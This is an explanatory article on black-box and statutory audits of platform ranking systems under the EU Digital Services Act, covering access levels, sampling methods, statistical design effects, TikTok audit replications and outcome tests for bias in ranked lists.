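# Black-box audits of ranking algorithms under the EU Digital Services Act, and what they offer for auditing AI models from outside

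## What is a black-box audit, and how does it differ from an audit under the Digital Services Act?

A black-box audit is a test in which the auditor sees only what goes into a system and what comes out of it. Academics and journalists run such tests on search engines, social media feeds and online marketplaces, often to check whether the software treats some people, sellers or opinions worse than others. An audit under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online services, checks whether a company complies with that law, and the auditor has a right to look inside the company. The largest platforms and search engines must pay an independent organisation to carry out this audit every year. Auditors of AI models now face the same choice between testing from outside and looking inside, because developers often let the public use a model but keep its workings private.

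### What a ranking system does, and why its owner hides it

A ranking system is software that selects and orders items for a user. The DSA's term is "recommender system", which the adopted text from the Council of the EU defines as any automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or to set its "relative order or prominence". This definition is broad enough to cover search results as well as feeds.

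The social network X has published much of its code, so its feed makes a good example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the software builds the "For You" timeline in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from accounts whose posts seem to fit the user's interests. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will engage with each post, and the software turns these predictions into a score. Filters remove posts that are unsafe, too old or already seen, and the software finally adds advertisements. Because the predictions are specific to each user, two people who open the app at the same moment can get quite different feeds.

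The ranking depends heavily on the weights in that score. According to a blog post that Bekavac and Mayer cite, the documentation from X's first code release in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If the author of the original post engaged with that reply, its weight rose to 150 times that of a like. Anyone who knows such weights can write posts to suit them, which is one reason companies don't like to publish them. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Reddit, a discussion site that published its code but kept secret the part that disguises vote counts, so that spammers could not use the published code against it. The other usual reason is that platforms regard their ranking code as valuable property and protect it as a trade secret.

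Secrecy can also hide a ranking that favours the company that runs it. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and that later listed other airlines' flights as well. Staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the list even when it wasn't the best one, and a group inside the company began choosing sorting criteria that favoured American's own flights, a practice it called "screen science". Travel agents and competitors noticed the bias without seeing the criteria, because the top result was so often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered that the ranking criteria and their weights be given to anyone who asked.

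Published code can leave out important parts of a ranking system. X released roughly 615,000 lines, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The parts that decide which posts to filter and how to rank the rest were among the hardest to inspect.

### Four kinds of access

How much an auditor can learn depends on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access, each with a parallel in buying a used car.

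With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and studies the outputs, much as a buyer test-drives a car. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the system itself. For an AI model, that means its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and the freedom to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around a system, including source code, training data, documents and the company's own test results.

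Outside-the-box access doesn't fit on a single scale with the other kinds. Someone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access but may know nothing about its training data, while an auditor with extensive company documents may never have run the system. Authors also use the terms differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, though usually not the training data, whereas Casper and colleagues classify all three as outside-the-box access.

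For ranking systems, black-box access usually means the same access as an ordinary user. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, describe an auditor who can only submit a request *x* to an algorithm *A* and record the answer *A(x)*. Suppose a flight-search site claims to sort flights by price. The auditor sends many requests and checks whether a more expensive flight ever appears above a cheaper one. A single case disproves the claim. If the auditor finds none, the result is only statistical reassurance, since no realistic number of requests covers everything a user might type. If the site promises only "relevance", the auditor has to collect many rankings and work out which factors (price, duration, number of stops, airline) correlate with a high position.

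### From fictitious job applicants to internet platforms

Sandvig and colleagues trace this method to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. In some audit studies, hired testers apply for a job or a mortgage in person. In others, researchers apply by letter. They might write equivalent résumés, put the name Emily on some and Lakisha on others, and randomly choose which employer receives which. If the résumés with the name Emily get more replies, the name is the best explanation, because the random assignment has evened out everything else. The researchers can reach this conclusion without learning how any employer made its decision.

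The letters give cleaner evidence than the testers, because two people always differ in more than race, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Both methods break an ordinary rule of research ethics, since the people studied haven't agreed to take part, and they lose time on fake applicants. Scholars have mostly accepted this because they consider the evidence important enough.

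By about 2010 researchers were applying the same reasoning to software. Lecture slides from Penn HCI trace discrimination testing back to Britain in the 1960s and give an early software example from 2013, when Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed a general programme of "algorithm audits" for internet platforms, with five designs that ranged from reading disclosed code to paying volunteers to run searches.

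They saw that the method would change when applied to platforms. A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among landlords in general, and no single landlord matters much. But only one search engine may matter (Google's share was as high as 98% in some countries), so auditing search means investigating a named company. That is closer to investigative reporting than to a survey, and the company is likely to fight back.

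Sandvig and colleagues also doubted that reading the code would be enough, even if a company handed it over. Engineers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate against users who aren't white. The harm may appear only when a complicated formula is applied to particular personal data, and the practical way to find it is to give the system inputs and look at the results. *Outside the Black Box* (Leerssen, 2024) takes up a related argument from Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann, that what a feed shows depends on its users as well as its code, that each keeps changing the other, and that even the operators can't fully predict the outcome. On that view, continuous observation of what a platform does is worth more than a one-time look at its algorithm.

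This makes outside testing more than a poor substitute for inside access. Its limitation, according to Bekavac and Mayer, is that it can show that a system behaves in a certain way but not why.

### Who audits, what they can see, and who pays

The company that runs a ranking system can test it with full access to its code and data, run live experiments, and consult the engineers who built it. It pays for this work itself and decides what to publish. The DSA also requires very large online platforms and search engines ("very large services") to assess their own "systemic risks" at least once a year. These are harms to society listed in Article 34, including the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, minors or fundamental rights. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated it.

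Independent researchers, at the other extreme, see only what users see and rely on university budgets, grants or a newsroom's money. Their work has also been legally risky. Sandvig and colleagues reported that a lawyer had told one of them that automatically collecting web pages was "almost certainly illegal" under US computer-crime law. Le Merrer and colleagues, using French law as their main example, concluded that an auditor without a right to audit, granted by law or by the platform, risks prosecution whatever the audit finds.

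The DSA has somewhat improved outside researchers' access to data. It entitles qualifying researchers to data that is already public on a very large service's pages. Under Article 40(4), a "vetted researcher" (one approved by a national regulator) can also obtain non-public data to study systemic risks. The regulator sends the request, and the company may ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the provision doesn't rule out access to source code, though the law doesn't mention it either. Even so, vetted researchers get only particular data for a particular project, with no right to enter the company's offices and question its engineers.

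Regulators have that right. The Commission can inspect a company's premises and records, and can require the company to give access to its algorithms and explain them. The national regulator in the country where the company is established can also demand data and require the company to explain how its ranking systems work and how it tests them. The very large services pay for the Commission's supervision through an annual fee, capped by law at 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income.

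The statutory auditor is the independent organisation that carries out the yearly audit under Article 37. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gets access that no researcher has. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules for these audits, obliges the company to open its data (including personal data), documents, IT systems, test environments, staff and premises to the auditor, and to help the auditor understand them.

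### Two meanings of "audit"

The statutory auditor has a right to inside access, while the outside researcher has no such right and relies on behavioural tests. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) explains that the literature often classifies audits as first-, second- or third-party by the auditor's independence from the company. This obscures the difference in access, because a university team with a few hundred fake accounts and a firm with access to the company's internal systems are both "third party".

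The two kinds of audit also have different purposes. The researcher wants to know what a system does, such as what it puts in a 13-year-old's feed. The statutory auditor has to decide whether the company met each of its legal obligations, and gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". This is much closer to an accountant's audit than to the housing studies of the 1970s. In principle, a company could have its paperwork in order and pass on an obligation, but still run a feed that looks bad in an outside test.

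A statutory auditor can both examine a company from the inside and test its systems from the outside. The Commission's rules require the auditor to examine the company's internal controls and its compliance with every duty, and to run its own tests where there is reasonable doubt or where it thinks them necessary. The regulation's recitals, which explain its provisions, list data scraping and adversarial testing among the options. But auditors had few ready-made methods for combining the two approaches. Panigutti and colleagues found that most, if not all, of the research literature on algorithm auditing assumes the auditor has no internal access.

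### Why AI models raise the same problem

Chatbot users, like people scrolling through a feed, can see the output but usually not the weights that produced it or the data behind those weights. Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that some developers of leading models kept most details private, and that the publicly known voluntary outside audits had relied mainly on inputs and outputs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that gave assessors more access generally did so under private contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A statutory auditor under the DSA can invoke Article 37 when a platform delays access, whereas an assessor working under a contract has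 only the access the developer agreed to.

Auditors disagree about how much this matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, partly because an AI system is easy to query repeatedly and the answers come directly from the system being audited. Casper and colleagues think black-box access alone is far from enough for a rigorous audit.

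Ranking algorithms and AI models are becoming harder to distinguish. The code X released in 2025 uses the company's own language model, Grok, in moderating, labelling and ranking posts. Bekavac and Mayer could see in the code where the feed calls Grok and what kinds of label it returns, but the release did not include Grok's weights or prompts.

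## How do outsiders sample what a ranking system shows?

A large platform builds a new ranking for almost every user and visit, and outside auditors can observe only a tiny part of the output. They therefore work from snapshots, which are records of what a system returned to a given account or query at a given moment, such as the first 50 videos in a new TikTok account's feed on a Monday morning in Vienna. "Snapshot sampling" has no standard definition in the research literature, but most plainly it means planning and collecting a set of snapshots to estimate what the system shows to a wider group of users or over a longer time.

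### From a question to an estimate

An auditor starts by choosing the population that the sample should represent. To measure how much harmful content a feed shows to teenagers, the auditor has to decide which ages, countries and weeks to cover, and whether to include teenagers who have just joined. For a search engine, the auditor mostly has to choose queries. The auditor can try to find out what people really type, or write a list of queries and accept that the results apply only to that list.

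Auditors also need to choose whether to describe what is on the platform or what users see there. A harmful video with a million views and one with no views each count as one video on the platform, but the first accounts for a million viewings and the second for none. Audits of ranking systems usually need to count viewings, because the ranking determines who sees what.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes how awkward these choices are in practice. A TikTok post can combine German text, French speech, English and French hashtags, and an English description, so a sample of "German content" depends on which of these the auditor counts. A study of election risks has to cover the weeks before the vote, or it will find too few violations. Searching by hashtag or keyword is convenient, but it misses people who discuss the topic in other words.

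After collecting the snapshots, researchers have to label them. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend a written codebook for each risk, at least two people to label every item, a measure of how often they agree, and a team of experts to settle disputes. Labelling by hand in this way is too slow for very large samples. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) encountered more than 80,000 different videos and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to sort them. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly in 95% to 98% of cases and the stance in 90% to 100%.

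Those are good scores, but small labelling errors can badly distort an estimate of something rare. If 5% of the videos in a feed are harmful, a classifier that flags all of them and 3% of the harmless ones will give an estimate of almost 8%. Collecting more videos doesn't help, because the classifier makes the same mistake on the new ones. Pecher and colleagues found that their model's topic errors were all false positives like these. They collected their test videos by searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", and videos found that way may be easier to classify than the average video in a feed.

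Finally, the auditor calculates an estimate and its margin of error. A common mistake at this step makes many samples look far more precise than they are. This section first covers the sources of the snapshots, because each has its own bias.

### Scraping

Scraping means running a program that opens a platform's pages and copies what they display, so the company doesn't have to hand over data. But Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) point out in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* that most scraping scripts don't imitate any user interaction, so they can't show how a feed responds to the person using it. Scripts also stop working when the site changes its layout, and many sites forbid scraping in their terms of service.

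Even for a simple search, the choice of tool can determine which videos are returned. *WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) searched TikTok for the same hashtags and keywords throughout August 2025, using both a commercial scraper and TikTok's official research interface. For the hashtags, the official interface returned about 442,000 results and the scraper about 10,000, with no video appearing in both sets.

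The scraper copied what TikTok chose to display on its search and hashtag pages, and these videos had far more views and likes than those from the official interface, which listed matching videos from newest to oldest. For the very common keyword "fyp" (for "For You page"), the official results covered only six minutes of posting, while the scraper's went back at least five years. A researcher with only the official set would conclude that hardly anyone watches most TikTok videos, whereas the scraped set would make popular videos seem common. Jeon and colleagues don't say which set better represents TikTok's videos, because nobody outside TikTok has the full collection to compare them with.

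### Sock-puppet accounts

A sock-puppet account is one that the auditor runs, usually with software, to imitate a user. The auditor chooses its age, location and behaviour, so they can run two accounts that differ in only one respect. The weakness is realism. Older sock puppets followed fixed rules, such as watching every video with a certain hashtag to the end, and real people are less predictable.

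Researchers have started to use language models to make the accounts more lifelike. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. They wrote 14 fictional users based on census figures and a Pew Research Center survey of Americans' political types. For every post, they gave GPT-4o one user's description, and it chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, half on the algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the "Following" feed, which lists posts from newest to oldest. "For You" showed more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than "Following".

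This gives richer behaviour than a script, but it is still a language model's simulation of a conservative pensioner or a progressive student. The researchers also told the model to interact at least once every five posts, so that X would have enough data. Real users may scroll for much longer without interacting.

An auditor should also check that the platform has detected the traits a test account is meant to have. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained accounts on partisan channels, then used the videos TikTok recommended to check whether it had detected each account's intended political leaning. They compared the order of the comments each account saw only after this check. Without it, two accounts might see the same comments simply because TikTok hadn't detected any difference between them.

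### Data donation

With data donation, real users give researchers a record of what a platform showed them. Some install a browser extension that records their feed. Others request a copy of their data from the platform, which is their right under EU data-protection law (the GDPR), and pass it on. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok histories and accepted only histories that covered at least 90 different days. It collected 4.2 million viewings of about 2.8 million different videos. Sock puppets can't easily match that scale, and donated data records how real users behave.

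The main problem with data donation is that the people who take part may differ from other users. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) cites evidence that people are more likely to donate if they trust the researchers and distrust Facebook. Such people may well use Facebook differently from everyone else. Many who agree to donate also never finish the process. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a comparison of four platforms in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. A study comparing the platforms could therefore mistake a difference between donors for a difference between feeds. A rule such as the 90-day minimum also excludes new and occasional users.

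Donated records have gaps as well. For *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), researchers paid participants an extra $15 for their TikTok files and received 100 valid donations, but the lists of likes and shares in the files were incomplete. A viewing history also doesn't contain the videos themselves, so researchers have to look them up afterwards, and by then some have disappeared.

### Official interfaces

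Some platforms offer researchers an official interface, or API, through which a program can request data from the company. This is more stable than scraping, but the company decides what the API returns. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much TikTok's and Instagram's APIs leave out. They ran one sock puppet on each platform, recorded every post in the two feeds (more than 4,000), and searched for the same posts through the APIs. They found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

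Much of the gap for Instagram came from a rule about account size. For a large part of the study, researchers had full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the posts in the feed came from smaller ones. Meta, which owns Instagram, has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude only about 2.5% of those posts. The 50% figure is therefore already out of date, but both interfaces still lack live streams and posts that vanish after a day. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that the TikTok interface also lacked, without explanation, the videos of at least 1% of creators and almost 10,000 advertisements.

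A more basic limit is that these interfaces mostly describe what is on the platform, and they don't record which posts the ranking system showed to whom. An auditor can use them to look up details of posts that a sock puppet or a donor has seen, but they are a poor substitute for the feed.

### Samples before and after moderation

Platforms remove some posts for breaking the law or their own rules, so what a sample contains depends on when it is taken. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples of what people try to post, taken before the content goes online, from samples of what remains after the platform's moderation. Normally only the company can take the first kind, so an outsider who finds little hate speech can't tell whether moderators caught a lot of it or people tried to post little.

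Platforms also keep moderating posts after they appear, and users delete posts themselves. When Bekavac and Mayer went back to the posts from their TikTok feed, between 18% and 23% had become unavailable within weeks. Up to one in ten of the missing posts had passed a million plays. Political posts disappeared more often, with 54% still online at the last check, compared with 79% of the others. At these rates, if half the posts in a feed were political, a researcher who collected the posts afterwards would find that only about 40% were political. To avoid this error, an auditor has to record each post when it appears in the feed.

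### Random samples and convenience samples

A simple random sample gives every member of the population the same chance of selection, while a convenience sample takes whatever is easiest to get. Only random selection lets a statistician calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. A large convenience sample can look precise and still be wrong, because adding more of the same kind of people doesn't correct for the missing ones.

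Outsiders cannot draw a random sample of a platform's users or posts because, unlike the companies, they have no list to draw from. Sekwenz and colleagues report that Snapchat checks a daily random sample of posts, with a stated margin of error of five percentage points. They also report that YouTube uses random samples to estimate how many violating videos its systems miss, but does not disclose the sample sizes.

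TikTok's official interface has a setting that is supposed to return videos in random order. When Jeon and colleagues turned it on, they got only about a tenth as many videos as they requested, and none of these appeared when the setting was off. They could not check whether the selection was random.

An auditor who does have a list can refine the sample in two ways. A stratified sample divides the population into groups, such as countries or languages, and draws from each one, so that small countries aren't left out. A size-weighted sample gives bigger items a better chance of being picked. If a video's chance rises in proportion to its views, a sample of videos becomes a sample of viewings, which is what most audits of ranking need.

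### Why 8,000 videos can be worth 730

Suppose an auditor runs forty accounts, each shown 200 videos, and 5% of the 8,000 videos are harmful. The textbook formula for the 95% margin of error on a share *p* from *n* observations is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives about 0.5 percentage points. The auditor might report that between 4.5% and 5.5% of videos are harmful.

That would be wrong, because the formula assumes that each video is independent evidence. The videos in one account's feed are related, since the system picks them for the same supposed person. An account that has been shown ten harmful videos is more likely than the others to be shown an eleventh. Statisticians measure this with a within-account correlation, which is 0 if the accounts are all alike and 1 if every account is shown either only harmful videos or none.

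Take a correlation of 0.05. It sounds negligible. With an average of 5%, it means that the accounts' underlying rates of harmful videos typically differ from the average by about five points, so that some accounts see almost none and others see 10% or more. Survey statisticians correct for this with the "design effect", which for accounts with *m* videos each and a correlation *ρ* is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* = 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95

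Dividing 8,000 by 10.95 gives about 730, so the sample is only as informative as 730 independent videos. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, more than three times the first answer, and the corrected range is roughly 3.4% to 6.6%.

The same formula shows that extra money is better spent on more accounts than on more videos per account. If each of the forty accounts watches 400 videos instead of 200, the margin of error falls only from 1.58 points to 1.55. However many videos they watch, forty accounts can never provide more information than 800 independent observations. With eighty accounts watching 200 videos each, the margin falls to 1.1 points. Auditors should therefore be wary of reports that emphasize the number of videos and mention the number of accounts only in passing.

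Morosini and colleagues deal with this problem in their audit of X. They collected more than 200,000 views of posts, averaged them within each account, and then averaged across accounts. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew fictional users at random from their 14, with some drawn twice and others left out, and measured how much the result changed. They resampled fictional users rather than accounts because the 80 accounts that share a description also share a way of behaving, so for claims about users in general the sample size is closer to 14 than to 200,000.

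The 1.6 points reflect only chance variation in which accounts the auditor happened to run. Bad labels, unrealistic accounts or a platform that treats suspected bots differently can add further error, which this arithmetic doesn't cover.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

A finding about a feed can also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two sock-puppet audits of TikTok's "For You" feed, one by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman (2022) and one by Karan Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). Both audits measured how strongly the feed reacts to a user's location and to watching, liking and following. The new team also borrowed similarity measures from a third study, by Sepehr Mousavi and colleagues.

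In January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's experiment, the researchers ran accounts in pairs. One account in each pair was a control, and the other differed from it in one respect, such as liking videos about pets and food or connecting from Romania. Each account went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart.

| What the audits measured | Earlier audits | Mosnar and colleagues, 2025 |
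|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the feeds of identical accounts | 35% | 10% |
| Strongest signal | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little extra effect | Strong effect when an account watched videos four times over |
| Share of videos that matched the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

Only the last result held up. The first row matters for every other audit of this kind because two accounts that behave identically now see very different videos. A difference between what two accounts see therefore means little until the auditor knows how much it varies between accounts that behave identically.

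The reversal between following and watching looks like the most important change, but it is also the least certain. When the team requested the accounts' data from TikTok under the GDPR after the experiment, the viewing histories were almost perfect, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people used only through TikTok's website. TikTok's ranking may never have received the follows, in which case the experiment is better evidence about the website than about any change in the algorithm. Researchers could test this with the method in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which runs sock puppets in TikTok's mobile app.

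There are other reasons for caution. In some of the earlier experiments, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the rest, which may explain the different result on watching time. The results also depend heavily on the measure used. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds in other countries had little in common with American ones. On a looser measure, feeds in different countries were about 65% similar and American feeds were 80–90% similar to one another, so location seemed much less important. Most of the experiments also used a single pair of accounts, and as the forty-account example shows, even a thousand videos from one account are mostly evidence about that account.

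The feed was measured only at the start and end of those three and a half years, so nobody can say when it changed and the old findings stopped holding. Mosnar and colleagues conclude that such findings often hold only in the short term, and warn that audits begun a few days apart may differ because different videos are popular. Yet when they ran some of their own experiments twice within a short period, the results didn't differ significantly. This evidence is consistent with audit findings holding for weeks but not for years.

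The work also shows why so few people repeat audits. It took about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked. TikTok's page layout changed several times during the experiment. About one video in four was now an advertisement, which the old software couldn't handle. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and another fifteen afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to drop the country.

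### What repeated snapshots can show

A single snapshot can show that a system produced a certain result. Two snapshots taken from identical accounts at the same moment show how much of that result is noise. Snapshots from the same account over several days show whether its feed is drifting. In the experiments by Mosnar and colleagues, accounts that liked videos on their chosen subjects at first saw fewer and fewer of them, but the share later rose sharply and overtook that of the accounts that only watched. An auditor who stopped early would have concluded that liking a video has no effect, or even reduces the number of similar videos shown.

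Repeated checks also show which posts disappear, as Bekavac and Mayer's did, but not exactly when they disappeared or who removed them. Over months or years, repeated checks can reveal changes in the platform itself. Several audits around the 2024 US election had found that TikTok steered users towards right-leaning videos. Pecher and colleagues, from the same Slovak institute as the replication team, ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026 and found a gradual drift the other way, towards videos critical of right-wing politics. They suggest US political events may be the reason. But their accounts, topics and methods also differed from those of the earlier audits, so it's hard to say how much TikTok had changed.

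A planned series would narrow this down. The auditor would use the same instructions, places and labels each time, and keep the recorded posts so that later researchers can relabel them. Starting new accounts in every round also helps, because an old account's feed changes partly as its own history grows. If identical new accounts were started in March and September, their feeds would differ mainly because of changes in what the platform does and what people post. Separating those two causes is harder, and whether a sample can ever show that the algorithm caused a change is a separate question.

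Morosini and colleagues published their careful audit of X in July 2026, but it used feeds from November 2024. X released its Grok-based code after those feeds were collected, so the result may not describe the present feed.

### Matching the sample to the purpose

A sample too weak for one audit purpose can be good enough for another. In a review written at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, Panigutti and colleagues sort audits by four purposes. They deliberately don't specify how an auditor should collect the data, but the strengths and biases of each data source suggest which purposes it suits.

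| Purpose | Example in the review | Sampling design that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-uncovering: find a harm that nobody has noticed | Booking.com users noticed that the site inflated low review scores | Convenience sample of users' own records, or a few sock puppets |
| Reverse engineering: learn which inputs change the output | Boeker and Urman's matched TikTok accounts | Sock puppets that differ in one respect, with identical pairs to measure noise |
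| Interface design: see how the page influences users | YouTube's comment section rewards provocative comments | Hand-picked screens, recorded on different devices and types of account |
| Risk-measuring: estimate how large a known risk is | Effect of viewing history on misinformation in YouTube recommendations | Random or stratified sample of many users, or many varied sock puppets, with checked labels |

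A risk-uncovering study needs only to show that something happens. If a journalist sets up a few accounts posing as 13-year-olds and one account's feed fills with videos about self-harm, that is worth reporting, however unrepresentative the accounts are. But the finding doesn't show how many real 13-year-olds have such a feed.

Reverse engineering doesn't need typical users either. It needs accounts that differ only in the factor under test, and enough of them that one odd account can't decide the result. For an interface study, the sample consists of screens. The review's example examined features such as how the most engaged-with comments appear at the top and how a downvote doesn't reduce a comment's upvote count. A few well-chosen screenshots can be more useful for this than thousands of random ones, though the auditor should check that other users see the same design.

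Risk-measuring is the most demanding purpose because it should produce a number that holds for a whole population. Sock puppets can show how a risk varies between kinds of user, but to estimate the risk across the population, researchers also need to know how many real users of each kind there are. Data donors are real users, but they are volunteers, so researchers have to recruit them from a representative panel or adjust for the groups that are missing. The platform could quickly draw the ideal sample from its own logs, and Panigutti and colleagues suggest that companies use such samples when they assess their own risks. A statutory auditor could also ask for one, and the EU's audit rules require auditors to justify the size of their samples and how they chose them.

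## What can be inferred from ranked results alone?

A good sample shows what a ranking system displayed, but not why. Suppose an auditor finds that a job site gives men 70% of the top places in its lists of candidates. The site may be favouring men, but it may also have more men to choose from, or it may have correctly predicted that recruiters will contact the men more often. Outcome-based inference means drawing conclusions about a system from its results, without seeing how it produced them. Most of the work is distinguishing between explanations like these.

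Researchers have tried at least four ways to draw inferences from ranked results. They check how well the ranked items perform afterwards, compare items that look equally good, compare the ranking with the pool it came from, or run an experiment. Each depends on an assumption that outsiders often can't check.

### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed the first approach in 1957 for yes-or-no decisions such as lending. Suppose a bank estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. If it cares only about money, it will set one cut-off, say 80%, and lend to everyone above it. If it dislikes lending to group B, it might accept B applicants only above 90%. An auditor can see who repaid, but not the bank's estimates. B borrowers who barely qualified will repay about 90% of the time, and A borrowers who barely qualified about 80%. If one group's borderline borrowers repay more often,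 the bank probably set a higher cut-off for that group.

The auditor doesn't need to know applicants' incomes or job histories, because repayment already reflects them. But this reasoning applies only to borrowers who barely qualified, and the auditor usually can't tell who they were. Averages over all borrowers can mislead, a problem economists call inframarginality. If group A includes many very safe applicants, A borrowers might repay 95% of the time on average and B borrowers 92%. The bank would then look biased against A, even if it holds B to the stricter standard.

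Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, extended Becker's test to rankings. They call a ranker unbiased if it orders candidates to get the highest expected value of

*w*₁*Y*₁ + *w*₂*Y*₂ + *w*₃*Y*₃ + …

Here *Y*₁ is the outcome for the candidate in first place (for example, whether a recruiter contacts them), *Y*₂ is the outcome for the one in second place, and so on. The weights *w* get smaller further down the list, so the optimal ranking puts the candidates with the best expected outcomes first, whatever their group.

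The test follows from imagining a swap. Take all the lists with an A candidate first and a B candidate second, and swap the two in every list. The average total changes by

(*w*₁ − *w*₂) × (average *Y*₂ − average *Y*₁).

Since *w*₁ is larger than *w*₂, the swap improves the total whenever the lower-placed candidates did better on average. An unbiased ranker's order already maximizes the total, so no such swap should help. Whichever group is placed higher, its candidates should do at least as well on average as those just below them.

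Suppose a job site shows recruiters two candidates at a time, one from each group, and an auditor collects 2,000 lists:

| Order | First candidate contacted | Second candidate contacted |
|---|---|---|
| A above B (1,000 lists) | 10% | 14% |
| B above A (1,000 lists) | 18% | 8% |

B candidates do better than A candidates whether the site ranks them above or below. Where A candidates come first, the site could improve its results by swapping the two, so it fails the test. It seems to require more of B candidates before putting them on top.

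A site can fail without anyone there disliking group B. A site that shuffled its candidates at random would fail whenever recruiters contacted one group more than the other, because it would be ignoring useful information. Roth and colleagues note that an algorithm can penalise a group simply because its training data understate how well that group does.

### How position and hidden qualities mislead

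Recruiters contact some candidates partly because they are at the top of the list. Suppose that in the lists with A above B, recruiters contacted 14% of the A candidates and 10% of the B candidates. Whether the site had the order right depends on how much being first raises a candidate's chances. If it raises them by half, recruiters would have contacted 15% of the B candidates had they been first, so B should have been above A. If it raises them by only a fifth, recruiters would have contacted 12%, and the site had the order right. The order is right as long as being first multiplies a candidate's chances by less than 1.4, the ratio of the two contact rates.

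To correct for this, the auditor multiplies the lower candidate's outcome by the position effect before comparing. A platform can measure the effect by showing some users results in random order, but measuring it is much harder for an outsider. The only error that ignoring the advantage of first place can cause is making a biased ranking look fair, so the ranking in the table would still fail after the correction.

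Qualities that the auditor can't see also hide bias. Suppose the site takes two percentage points off every B candidate's predicted contact rate. In half of the lists with A on top, the A candidate's true rate is 20% and the B candidate's is 10%, so the penalty doesn't change the order. In the other half, the rates are 10% for A and 11% for B, and A comes first only because of the penalty. The auditor can't tell these lists apart and sees averages of 15% for A and 10.5% for B, so the site passes.

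Roth and colleagues prove that whenever the results pass the test, an unbiased ranker with some hidden information could have produced them. Passing therefore doesn't show that a ranking system is unbiased. Small penalties are easier to detect in long lists, where neighbouring candidates are closer in quality. Comparing candidates who share the features that the auditor can see also helps.

The definition of bias is also narrow. A ranker can pass while giving one group far fewer top places if that group's outcomes are worse. If recruiters themselves avoid B candidates, a site that accurately predicts recruiters' behaviour will pass and reproduce their prejudice.

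The researchers tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that chose which members to notify about a job. It scored each member on how likely they were to apply and attract a recruiter's attention. For each of about 193,000 jobs, the team ranked up to 11 notified members by score and compared the outcomes of neighbours. Where a man ranked just above a woman, the man did better on average. Men also did better on average where the woman ranked just above the man, which means the algorithm was underrating men. This second result held at all ten positions and was statistically significant at eight.

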